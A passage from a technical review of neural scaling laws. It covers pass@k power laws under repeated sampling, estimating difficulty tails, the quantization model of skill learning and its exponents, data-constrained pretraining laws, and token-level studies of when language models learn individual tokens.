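That agreement mainly checks the fitted shape, since both numbers come from the same counts of successes. The researchers also found that each problem's own curve fell exponentially, but the standard estimator makes these curves nearly exponential whatever the success counts are. This evidence for the mechanism is hardly needed, because Brown's attempts were independent draws from a fixed model. In a second data set, one model succeeded on every item within the sampling budget and so had no hard tail. Its failures fell faster than a power law, as the theorem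 predicts.

A bigger reservation is that the theorem describes the limit in which success approaches 100%, and much of the Pythia data is far from that limit. At 10,000 attempts, the smallest model's fitted curve gives a negative log success rate of 1.34 but a failure rate of 0.74. When the two quantities differ this much, a power law in one isn't a power law in the other, so the fitted exponent of 0.194 need not be the tail exponent.

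*DecompRL* (2026) offers an interpretation of the whole curve. If a problem takes about 1/p attempts to solve, Brown's formula implies that the logarithm of the number of attempts follows a Gumbel distribution across problems. This is a bell-like curve with a longer tail towards hard problems, and it typically arises as the distribution of the largest of many random quantities. *DecompRL* therefore suggests imagining that each problem has several latent dimensions of difficulty and that the worst one determines how hard the problem is.

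This also gives the width of the spread in success rates. The fitted curves have standard deviations of 1.5 orders of magnitude for the largest Pythia model and 2.9 for the smallest. A single problem's transition from failure to success has a width of 0.56 orders. Because the squares of these widths add, the success rates are spread over about 1.4 and 2.8 orders, so nearly all of the gradualness comes from differences between problems.

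### Estimating a tail from few attempts

The theorem suggests a way to forecast pass@k with less compute: estimate the spread of success rates and calculate the curve from it. Estimating the spread is difficult because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 will usually have no successes in 100 attempts. A researcher can't measure that problem's rate from those attempts, but can count how many problems had no successes.

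The distributional estimator of Schaeffer and colleagues uses that count. It divides the range of success rates into bins, the lowest running from 0 to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts, and chooses the distribution that best reproduces the number of problems in each bin. The shape of that distribution near zero gives the exponent. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the estimator's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the pass@k curve. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute for the same accuracy.

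It did less well on real data. In a follow-up, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, an overlapping team (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that the method put too much weight near zero and consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. They instead fitted a Beta distribution to the raw success counts and spent more of the sampling budget on the hardest problems. Their forecasts, for k up to 1,000, came closest to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem, while straight-line fits sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

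All these forecasts depend on an assumed shape for the part of the spread that nobody has observed. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) show that with n attempts per problem, the success counts determine only n numbers describing the spread (its first n moments), and very different spreads can share all of them. In one of their examples, a uniform spread and a spread concentrated on a limited set of values produce identical counts at n = 64. But the failure rate after k attempts falls as 1/(k + 1) under the uniform spread and eventually exponentially under the other. Testing more problems with the same n doesn't help to distinguish them.

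They used Brown's data to calculate how precisely an evaluation with 16 attempts per problem could determine the failure rate at k = 1,000 attempts, even with unlimited problems. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the rate remained uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to over 2,600. With 64 attempts per problem, the remaining range on MATH was only about 3%, so the practical advice is to run more attempts per problem.

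An example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, shows how inaccurate a smooth fit can be. Of 127 problems, one had a success rate of 0.13% and the rest were above 20%. After 1,000 attempts, that problem accounted for nearly all the failures. The Beta forecast understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85.

Outliers like this also end any power law on a finite benchmark, because eventually only the hardest problem matters and failure falls exponentially. With 128 problems drawn from the Beta(0.5, 1) spread, that would typically happen at around 16,000 attempts.

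### How training changes the tail

The theorem takes the spread of difficulty as given, but training changes it. Noam Levi's *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derived power-law pass@k from Beta-distributed failure rates, and Levi's later paper, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), models how training changes the spread. In its Latent Instance Difficulty model, most of the network stays fixed, and training adjusts only a final linear layer that predicts a number.

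Each input has a correct mean answer, but the observed answers scatter around it with variance σ²/τ. The precision τ differs between inputs, and inputs with small τ are hard. The share of inputs with τ below a small value t is proportional to t^(β/2). Training uses one noisy answer per input. The test draws k fresh answers and counts a success if any of them lies within a fixed tolerance of the model's prediction. This reverses ordinary pass@k, where the model's outputs vary and the correct answer is fixed, but Levi argues that the reversal affects only constants, not exponents.

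If the model has learned the mean perfectly, the chance that one draw lands within a narrow tolerance is proportional to the height of the bell curve, and therefore to √τ. In that case, the share of inputs with a success rate below x is proportional to x^β, and the failure rate falls as k^(−β).

An undertrained model also misses the mean by some amount B, which multiplies its success rate by exp(−B²τ/2σ²). Large misses are rare if B follows a bell curve, but they make success exponentially unlikely. For a given τ, the two effects combine into another power-law tail. Its exponent γ(N), where N is the number of training examples, is inversely proportional to the model's average squared error. The smaller exponent dominates, so the observed slope is

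β_eff(N) = min(β, γ(N))

Once examples outnumber adjustable parameters, the squared error falls as 1/N, and γ(N) rises in proportion to N. More training therefore makes the pass@k curve steeper until its exponent reaches β. After that, further training still lowers the curve but no longer changes its slope.

Levi derives a rule for dividing compute from this. A developer divides a fixed amount of compute between N training examples, which use c_N each, and k attempts, which use c_k each, to minimise a weighted sum of training error and pass@k failure. At the optimum, the last unit of compute reduces this sum equally whether it goes to training or attempts. While the exponent is still rising, training has an additional benefit proportional to log k, because a larger exponent helps more when there are many attempts. Raising the exponent by 0.1 halves the failure rate at 1,000 attempts but cuts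 it by only about a fifth at 10. The rule is therefore to train until the exponent is close to its limit and then use the remaining compute for attempts. In practice, the developer trains the model once but runs attempts on every query, so c_k would have to include the compute for an attempt at every query the model will ever receive.

Simulations reproduced the steepening and the plateau. Levi also ran two experiments on real data:

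- **Image labels.** He trained a linear layer on features from an image classifier, using human disagreement about each picture as the noise. The slope rose with N and levelled off. The experiment generated its answers from bell curves with those variances, however, so it built in much of the model it was testing.
- **School mathematics.** A larger language model wrote solutions to GSM8K problems, and a small one trained on between 10 and 6,309 of them. The small model's pass@k slope also rose and then flattened, although its measured training error was unstable.

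The second experiment is closer to practice, but it can't show whether the limit comes from the problems or from the small model. Levi acknowledges that the plateau may depend on the architecture, and that stronger models may effectively simplify a task. The training analysis also assumes β above 2, while the Pythia exponents are all below 0.4. He argues that the results for repeated attempts hold for smaller β too, as long as the model eventually learns the mean. The Pythia exponents rise with model size, as he conjectures for language models, but they show no clear plateau.

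Some training has the opposite effect. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, greatly improved pass@1, but its advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew to 16. The usual explanation is that such training concentrates a model on fewer approaches, so repeated attempts add less. Levi's model has no mechanism for this because in it, training only reduces error.

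### Where the exact result stops applying

The theorem requires independent attempts with a fixed success rate. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this excludes a model that reflects on its earlier answers or repairs code after seeing an error message. Those methods can do better than independent attempts, or worse if the model keeps repeating the same mistake. In either case, the spread of pass@1 no longer determines the curve.

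Someone also has to recognise the correct answer among the attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Its pass@10 is 97%, but a majority vote over many attempts will almost always choose the wrong answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) documents a related problem with a sampling method that favours outputs to which the model assigns high probability. The method raised the total probability of correct answers, but it raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer by more. Power-law gains in pass@k are therefore most useful for tasks with answers that can be checked reliably, such as formal proofs or code with good tests.

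*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law and then relates pass@k to the number of problems solved for a given cost. A user who can check answers can stop as soon as a problem is solved. By the earlier calculation for separate effort, and ignoring the effort of checking, stopping early raises the exponent from b to b/(1 − b) when b is below 1. For example, an exponent of 0.37 measured against attempts allowed becomes 0.59 against attempts made.

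Problems with no recorded success are harder to deal with. Singh and Singh found that 87 of the 140 programming-contest problems in Brown's data for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had no successes in 10,000 attempts. Enough attempts will eventually solve these problems if their success rates are tiny but positive, but if some rates are exactly zero, the failure rate levels off above zero and the power law in k no longer holds.

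Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) looked for such a ceiling by running GPT-5 on each of 290 problems 32 times. The share solved at least once rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32, and the gain from each doubling shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. The local exponent, calculated from the number of unsolved problems, fell from 0.12 at the first doubling to 0.04 at the last, whereas under a pure power law it would have stayed constant. Another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no successes, and Epoch AI guessed that the curve would level off below 50%. But it couldn't rule out very small success rates. In its example, a problem with ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, takes about 709 attempts to have a 50% chance of being solved.

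Any ceiling applies only to a given model and its tools. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model in the collection had solved. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That is about half of all the problems, slightly above the estimated ceiling for GPT-5.

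The spread of difficulty also depends on the people who choose a benchmark's problems. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power-law tails appear partly because people design benchmarks with a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers are more likely to publish a striking power law than an unremarkable curve. If they are right, we can infer little from a particular benchmark's exponent about how quickly repeated attempts would raise the success rate on problems that nobody selected for a test.

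## Skills learned in order of frequency

The theorem about repeated attempts at a fixed problem doesn't apply directly to training, because the model changes with every batch of examples. A similar theorem does apply if difficulty means rarity in the training data. Several theories derive the exponents of training only from how quickly the frequencies of skills fall off.

### Learning a feature on first sight

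Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, set out to find the simplest model that produces a power law. Each example contains one feature, such as a word, and the feature determines the correct answer. The learner memorises every feature it sees, along with its answer, and fails only on features it has never seen. If feature i occurs with probability θ_i, then

expected error after n examples = Σ θ_i · (1 − θ_i)^n

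As in Zhao and Ren's model, (1 − θ_i)^n is the chance that feature i hasn't yet appeared. Each feature also counts in proportion to θ_i, because common features appear more often in the test.

With m equally common features, the error is about e^(−n/m), so with 1,000 features it would be 0.0045% after 10,000 examples. If frequencies instead follow Zipf's law, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(α+1)). After n examples, the learner has probably seen the features with frequencies above about 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(α+1)). The combined frequency of all features beyond rank i is proportional to i^(−α), so the error falls as n^(−α/(α+1)). At α = 0.1, the exponent is only 0.091. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives both results in a more general account of learning, with "situations" in place of features.

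Standard statistical models with a fixed number of parameters have errors that fall as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), much faster than the loss of language models falls. Hutter therefore conjectured that small exponents require data of unbounded complexity. A small exponent also requires low-ranked features to make up a large share of the total frequency. If frequencies instead fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n even with infinitely many features.

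Hutter tested the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, whose word frequencies roughly followed a Zipf law with α near 0. A power law fitted the resulting learning curve reasonably well. The fit worsened as n grew because a finite text has a rarest word, so the error eventually falls exponentially. Noise in the answers adds an error term of order n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), depending on the error measure, but does not change the Zipf term's exponent.

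The learner never generalises from one feature to another, and Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. The model also doesn't account for network size.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced features with skills and added a limit on what a network can hold. They call a skill a quantum. It might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, but a model either has it or doesn't. Their theory rests on three hypotheses:

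1. Prediction problems break down into discrete skills, and a model's performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn them in that order. Scaling therefore only changes how many skills a network learns.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use the skills follow a power law, so the k-th skill has frequency p_k = k^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1). The zeta function ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1.

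They also assume, to begin with, that each prediction uses a single skill and that learning any skill lowers the loss on the relevant predictions from L₀ to L∞. A model with the first n skills then has the average loss

L = L∞ + (L₀ − L∞) · Σ p_k, summed over all k > n

For large n, the sum is close to n^(−α)/(α · ζ(α+1)). The reducible loss therefore falls as n^(−α).

A small α makes this decline very slow. At α = 0.083, the 2,400 most common skills account for half of all uses, but covering three quarters takes about 10 million skills. Michaud and colleagues checked whether the result depends on every skill lowering the loss by the same amount. If an untrained model starts with a larger loss on rarer skills, equal to −log p_k, the power law gains a logarithmic correction but keeps its exponent in the long run.

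The next step is to relate n to the resources used in training.

If each skill takes up c parameters, a network with N parameters has room for n = N/c skills, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).

**Data.** Suppose a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A data set of D examples contains about D · p_k examples of skill k, so the rarest skill the network can learn is skill n, where D · p_n = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). This is Hutter's exponent. Requiring many examples instead of one mainly makes the curve less noisy.

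**Training steps.** If the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k, the same calculation gives the exponent α/(α+1) for steps.

The theory therefore ties two measurable exponents together. If halving the loss takes 2^r times the parameters, it should take 2^(r+1) times the data. OpenAI's 2020 results don't fit this. Halving the loss took 2^13 times the parameters, which would imply 2^14 times the data, but it took only 2^11. Other studies come closer. Michaud and colleagues collected published exponents and found that most of the values from one large study had loss falling more slowly with data than with parameters, as the theory predicts. They considered the evidence too messy to settle the matter.

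### The compute exponent

Training compute is about 6ND. Learning n skills takes parameters proportional to n and data proportional to n^(α+1), so compute grows as n^(α+2). Since the reducible loss falls as n^(−α),

L − L∞ ∝ C^(−α/(α+2))

The general rule for splitting a budget between parameters and data, b = pq/(p + q), gives the same answer with p = α and q = α/(α+1).

This is the threshold model in another form. The k-th skill has a compute threshold proportional to k^(α+2). If a "task" is one prediction drawn at random from text, the share of tasks with thresholds above C is the combined frequency of all the skills beyond rank n, which falls as C^(−α/(α+2)). The tail exponent is therefore

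κ = α/(α+2)

| Skill-frequency exponent α | Parameters: α | Data and steps: α/(α+1) | Compute: α/(α+2) | Compute multiple to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.040 | 36 million |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.286 | 0.167 | 64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 8 |

Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models. This implies a compute exponent of 0.040, compared with OpenAI's 0.050. With the lower exponent, halving the loss takes 36 million times the compute instead of a million times. For training steps, the theory's exponent is too high. It predicts 0.077, while Pythia's training curves give values between 0.037 and 0.06.

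The exponents also aren't directly comparable, because the 0.083 comes from a power law fitted to the whole loss, while the theory concerns only the part above the floor. Subtracting a floor raises the exponent, so 0.040 is better read as a rough prediction.

The theory predicts more accurately how to divide a compute budget C between model size and data. The best number of parameters grows as C^(1/(α+2)) and the best amount of data as C^((α+1)/(α+2)). At α = 0.083 the exponents are 0.48 and 0.52, so model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended almost the same split.

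Returns to compute look much better when measured by the number of skills a model learns than by how well it predicts text. The number of skills grows as C^0.48, where C is compute, so ten times the compute gives the model about three times as many. The same increase lowers the reducible loss by only 9%, because the new skills are rarely needed to predict text. Whether that is a poor return depends on how valuable rare skills are relative to how often they are used.

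### Abrupt subtasks under a smooth average

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity to test whether a neural network would behave as the theory assumes. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 contain a single 1, whose position indicates which of 500 subtasks to do. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the other 100 bits, and the correct answer is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The network has to learn the three positions from examples. Finding only two doesn't help, because the third bit alone can flip the answer.

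The researchers gave the subtasks Zipf frequencies with α = 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, and the rarest appeared about once in 17,000. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on data sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped. It generally dropped first on the common subtasks, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, close to a power law. The network did not learn a given subtask at all below a certain amount of data or a certain width, although the results for width were noisier.

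The experiment tested whether ordinary training picks up skills roughly in order of frequency, and it did. It couldn't test whether the subtasks in natural text have these frequencies or are equally difficult, because both properties were built in. With α = 0.4, the loss should have fallen with training steps at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Michaud and colleagues traced this partly to learning times, which grew as p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1), so rare subtasks took less time than expected.

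That correction only raises the predicted exponent to 0.35. The list's finite length may explain much of the remaining gap. An infinite Zipf list always has more rare skills to learn, but this one stops at 500. Once a network has learned the 50 most common subtasks, the remaining error falls with the number learned at a local exponent of about 0.66, rather than the 0.4 expected for an infinite list. The same thing would happen to a language model if the supply of useful skills in text ran out.

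### An S-curve for each skill

The quantization model assumes that each skill is either fully learned or not learned at all, and it also assumes how long each skill takes to learn. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives both from the dynamics of training. Its model starts with a function for each skill that computes the skill perfectly, and learns only how strongly to use each function. This strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, a_k · b_k, to imitate a two-layer network.

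The product is what makes learning abrupt. Training changes a_k at a rate that depends on b_k, and the reverse, so while both are small almost nothing happens. As one grows it speeds up the other. If r is the strength of a skill at the start, as a fraction of its final value, then after training time t the fraction is

R_k(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) · e^(−g · p_k · t))

where g is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the scale of the output. This is an S-curve whose midpoint comes at a time proportional to 1/p_k, as the quantization model assumed.

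Frequency enters the formula only through the product p_k · t. On a logarithmic time axis, every skill therefore has the same curve, shifted by its frequency, which is the convolution described earlier for gradual transitions. A skill that starts at 1% of its final strength takes 2.8 times as much training to reach 90% as to reach 10%. The frequencies of the 500 parity subtasks span a factor of 6,000, so the average over them would be smooth. Above a skill's threshold, its error also falls exponentially, which is much too fast to affect the long-run exponent, so the spread of frequencies determines that exponent.

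For this model, Nam and colleagues proved the exponents α for parameters (N), α/(α+1) for data and for training time (t), and α/(α+2) for compute, defined as parameters times training time. Each theorem requires the other resources to be plentiful. For example, the time exponent holds when N^(α+1) is much larger than t, so that model size doesn't limit learning. The best use of compute is to keep N^(α+1) and t comparable, so that training lasts just long enough to learn the rarest skill the model can hold.

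The compute theorem also requires the number of examples to be much larger than t³. Language-model developers mostly use each example about once, so their data grow only in proportion to training time. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that case, but the exponent may still hold, since the condition is there to make the proof work.

A real network has to discover each skill before it can strengthen it. The researchers allowed for this with a single constant, which they set by training a two-layer network on one parity task. The network learned about 22 times more slowly than the model. With that constant fixed, the model predicted when a network trained on five tasks at α = 0.6 would learn each one. According to the formula, the fifth task takes about 13 times as long to learn as the first. A transformer gave an equivalent result.

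This is better evidence than a fitted power law because the researchers predicted the individual curves, not just their average. But five equally hard parity tasks are very different from language. The agreement may also depend on the training method. Nam and colleagues used plain gradient descent, whereas Michaud and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that enlarges the updates for parameters with small gradients. That could be why rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected in the 500-task experiment.

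### When data run short

The usual scaling law adds one term for parameters to another for data, so doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. This can't hold in the quantization model, because a small network that has already filled its capacity gains nothing from examples of further skills.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this where the difference matters most. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, repeating the text many times and tuning the training settings for each combination. The advantage of more text grew with model size, contrary to the additive law.

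They compared several formulas. One, based on a 2026 essay by Michaud, puts both limits into the number of skills learned:

L = L∞ + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, and A and B are constants. With unlimited text the reducible loss falls as N^(−α), and with an unlimited model it falls as U^(−α/(1+α)), so both of the earlier exponents survive. Xu and colleagues' own version, SoftQ, adds a constant ρ that controls how sharply the model passes from one limit to the other:

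L = L∞ + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

| Law | Fitted constants | Typical error, all 20 models | Typical error, predicting the 400-million-token models from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Skill-based, without ρ | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The skill-based law, SoftQ, had half the error of the additive law and used one fewer constant. A seven-constant law that other researchers designed for repeated data did no better than the additive law on the held-out models. SoftQ also fitted best on a separate set of models from another group.

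These results support the idea that parameters and data jointly limit what models learn. They are weaker evidence about skills, because any theory in which the scarcer resource limits the benefit of the other would predict the same pattern, and nothing in the quantization model determines ρ. The fitted values also give reason for caution about α. For an infinitely large model, the fitted exponent for data is 0.125, which corresponds to α = 0.14 and a compute exponent of 0.067, well above the 0.040 obtained from Pythia. The fit puts the loss floor at 0.31, but the best models trained on 100 million tokens were still above 3.3, so the floor is uncertain, which makes the exponent uncertain too.

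### Common skills that are costly to learn

All the derivations so far assume that skills are equally hard to learn and differ only in how often they come up. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) let the number of parameters and amount of data needed vary from skill to skill. In their analysis, raising these requirements changes the coefficients of the scaling law but leaves the exponent at α. They used this to explain why a more expressive architecture, one that can represent some tasks transformers can't, might make training more efficient overall. When some skills need fewer parameters and less data, more of both are left for learning the others. Their hybrid model with 7 billion parameters needed 35% fewer tokens than a comparable transformer to reach the same loss.

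The exponent stays the same even if some skills need many more examples than others, as long as the number needed is unrelated to a skill's frequency. Suppose the share of skills needing more than τ examples falls as τ^(−μ). By a calculation like the one for κ and β, the loss then falls with data as a power law whose exponent is the smaller of μ and α/(α+1), which is 0.077 at α = 0.083. For μ to be the smaller, more than a tenth of skills would have to need at least 10^13 times as many examples as the skills that need the fewest. Skill frequencies already vary so widely that ordinary differences in the number of examples needed don't change the exponent.

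A trend in costs is another matter. If the parameters a skill needs, multiplied by the examples it needs, grow with its rank as k^s, the compute exponent becomes

κ = α/(α + 2 + s)

At α = 0.083, the exponent drops from 0.040 to 0.027 if rare skills are harder to learn, with s = 1. It rises if rare skills are easier to learn, perhaps because they reuse what the model learned from common ones, and s = −0.42 would reproduce OpenAI's 0.050. Without an independent measurement of s, that match is weak evidence, since some value of s will fit almost any small exponent. Differences in how difficulty changes with rarity could also explain why LSTMs have a shallower slope than transformers, as Gundlach and colleagues found. An LSTM's exponent would be lower if skills became steadily harder for it to learn as they got rarer, but not if all skills were harder by the same factor.

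The number of examples a skill requires affects individual skills much more than it affects the average. A skill's data threshold is τ_k/p_k, the number of examples it requires divided by how often it occurs. A skill that one prediction in 1,000 needs, but which takes 10 million examples to learn, as some kind of multi-step arithmetic might, has a threshold of 10 billion tokens. So does an obscure fact that comes up once in 100 million predictions and takes 100 examples to learn. A model would learn both at the same point in training, although the first is needed 100,000 times more often.

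In the frequency-ordered theory, the nth skill removes about α/n of the remaining reducible loss, so progress becomes smoother as a model learns more skills. A common skill that is hard to learn breaks this pattern, because the model learns it late and it reduces the loss by much more than the other skills learned around that time. But the arithmetic skill in the example accounts for only 0.1% of the total possible reduction in loss, so learning it would be hard to see in the average loss even though the score on an arithmetic test would jump.

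This weakens one practical use of the theory. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a future ability by estimating how often it would help to predict text. Frequency alone gives the right date only if the ability is about as hard to learn as others, and the abilities people most want to forecast, such as long chains of reasoning, are among the least likely to be of typical difficulty.

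### Skills that depend on other skills

The theory also treats skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a network of dependencies might be more realistic, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for leaving out how skills build on one another. Michaud and colleagues also considered it risky to assume that everything a model learns is discrete. On most tokens, the loss of real language models improves at several scales rather than one, and they could explain this only by supposing that many skills contribute to a single prediction.

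If skills have prerequisites, a model can learn a common skill only after it has learned the rarest or hardest skill that the common one builds on. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes training as a process in which the model can, at each point, learn only the skills whose prerequisites it already has. Which one it learns next depends on how many examples require the skill and how hard the skill is to learn from the model's current state. Learning one skill changes the difficulty of the next, so skills have no fixed difficulty and no fixed order of usefulness.

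Some dependencies leave the exponent unchanged in the long run. Suppose a task needs five skills, and the model lacks each one independently with probability U. The failure rate is 1 − (1 − U)^5, which is close to 5U once U is small. But with κ = 0.04, U doesn't become small at any realistic amount of compute. The model succeeds 3% of the time when U is a half. Reducing U to a quarter takes 36 million times as much compute and raises the success rate to 24%. Over the observable range, such tasks would improve along a different curve from the loss.

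Dependencies can also make a task hard to learn even when nothing in it is rare. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with data generated by a hierarchy of rules, in which each symbol expands into a group of symbols, and those expand again. If there are v symbols, each with m equally likely expansions, and L levels, the learning curve is S-shaped and centred at about v · m^L examples. With ten symbols and ten expansions each, the centre is at about 100,000 examples for four levels and a million for five.

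So a single hierarchy gives an abrupt transition even though no rule is rare. A mixture of tasks with different depths could still give a power law. Suppose each extra level multiplies the threshold by ten, and 90% of the tasks that need a given level also need the next one. The unsolved share then falls by 10% for every tenfold increase in data, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.046. This exponent is in the range that theories of frequency were built to explain, but here it comes entirely from differences in task depth.

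## When individual tokens are learned

These theories predict that the smooth fall in a language model's average loss combines many separate drops, each on the tokens whose prediction depends on a newly learned skill, whether rarity or depth makes that skill hard to learn. The average alone can't confirm this, so researchers have looked for the drops in the loss on individual tokens.

### An early test on Pythia

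In 2023 Michaud and colleagues looked in the Pythia models for the skills they had hypothesized. They ran models of 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens of held-out text and recorded the loss on every token.

The results were messier than in the parity problem, where a network had either learned a subtask or hadn't. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens, but the tokens did not fall into separate learned and unlearned groups. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, meaning that the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

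On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that requires a single skill. Many others improved at several sizes. The earlier explanation, that each of these tokens draws on many skills, is difficult to test because a token that improves through many small skills looks much like one that improves gradually with no discrete skills. Each model size had only one training run, so some of the sharp drops could have been noise.

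To find the skills themselves, they grouped tokens by their gradients. A token's gradient describes how its loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be similar. The method takes a lot of compute, so they applied it only to the smallest model and to 10,000 tokens that this model predicted confidently and correctly. Many of the resulting clusters made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing a numbered sequence. Most clusters mostly contained the same token, but the model usually had a common reason for predicting it.

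If each cluster is a skill, its size shows how often the model uses that skill. Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that cluster size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08 on log-log axes. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

The two slopes agree within the error, but the error is too large for this to mean much. Slopes between −1.04 and −1.44 correspond to values of α between 0.04 and 0.44. Under the quantization model, halving the reducible loss could take anywhere from about 50 times to about 2 quadrillion times the compute. The method is also biased, since it returned a slope of −1.1 when Michaud and colleagues tried it on the parity problem, where they had built in a slope of −1.4. Because they chose only tokens that the smallest model already predicted well, the clusters could not include the rare skills that determine the long-run exponent.

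### Fitting a drop to every token

Wang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They asked whether the average loss follows a power law because of the training process as a whole, a power law in each token's own loss, or differences in when the model learns each token. They did more than 110 training runs, varying one resource at a time.

| Resource varied | Models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 300 billion tokens |
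| Data | 50 runs of a model with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models, each trained on 10 billion tokens | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters |

To each validation token they fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid:

loss(a) = ℓ + Δ · [1 − σ(λ · (a − τ))]

Here a is the number of steps, the amount of data or the model size, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss starts near ℓ + Δ and ends near ℓ. It falls most steeply at τ, the learning time, and λ determines how sudden the drop is. The rate at which the loss falls is then a pulse centred on τ. The fit also allowed the loss to rise, because models sometimes forget.

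The distribution of τ across tokens, which Wang and colleagues call the learning-time spectrum, had a heavy tail along all three axes and roughly followed a power law. Many tokens were learned early, and fewer and fewer were learned later. The pulses were similar for early and late tokens and varied little across seven kinds of text, from general web pages to code. For each kind of text, the median size of the drop was within 5% of the overall median, and the median sharpness was within 16%.

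Wang and colleagues then replaced the individual pulses with a single average pulse and convolved it with the spectrum. The result closely matched the rate at which the average loss fell along each axis. They also tested models with only 19 million parameters, varying the training texts and the ways of splitting text into tokens. In these tests, the same method explained between 95.5% and 98.8% of the variation in how fast the average loss fell.

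If this account is right and the drops are narrow and equal in size, the density of learning times must fall as τ^(−1−b), where b is the scaling exponent, just as the density of thresholds does in a power-law spread. At b = 0.05, each tenfold extension of training would bring 11% fewer drops than the previous one. Wang and colleagues don't state an exponent for their measured spectrum of learning times, so a reader can't compare it with the values that theories of skill frequency predict.

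### How much of the match is arithmetic

The average loss is the average of the token losses, so if the sigmoids follow the individual losses closely, their average has to follow the average loss. This part of the agreement would hold for any distribution of learning times, so it doesn't explain why the distribution has a heavy tail.

Using one shared pulse adds a real but modest condition. If the pulses are narrow compared with the whole training run, their exact shape hardly affects the total, and the reconstruction works as long as late drops are about as large as early ones. It would have failed if every token's loss had followed the same smooth power law. A power law falls fastest at the beginning, so the fitted learning times would have bunched near the start and could not have accounted for later progress.

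The shared shape also comes partly from the method, because all sigmoids look the same apart from their height and width. The informative finding is that height and width change little with learning time. This conflicts with the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, even though that model also gives every skill the same curve. Its curves match on a logarithmic time axis, so the loss on a skill learned at step 100,000 should take 100 times as long to drop as the loss on one learned at step 1,000. Wang and colleagues measured time in ordinary steps and found pulses of similar width throughout. Perhaps real models learn later skills faster because they can build on earlier ones, but that is a guess.

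The fitted drops also don't look much like a switch from not knowing a token to knowing it. The median drop was 0.815, which means the model roughly doubled the probability it gave the correct token. In the parity problem, by contrast, the loss on a learned subtask fell to nearly zero.

Another token-level study, *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, describes the curves differently. It reports experiments with OLMo-2, an open language model, trained on several different amounts of data. The losses on individual tokens were noisy and had no obvious common shape, though a power law fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The familiar scaling law appeared only after averaging over enough tokens. In both studies, averaging smooths out large differences between tokens.

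Noise could explain part of the disagreement. A sigmoid has four adjustable constants and will fit a "drop" to some random fluctuations, while a power law can fit a noisy step acceptably. The sigmoid also allows only one drop per token, so it can't represent the tokens on which Michaud and colleagues saw improvement at several sizes. Fitting both curves to the same tokens, and to artificial tokens with gradual improvement and realistic noise, would be a better test than fitting either curve alone.

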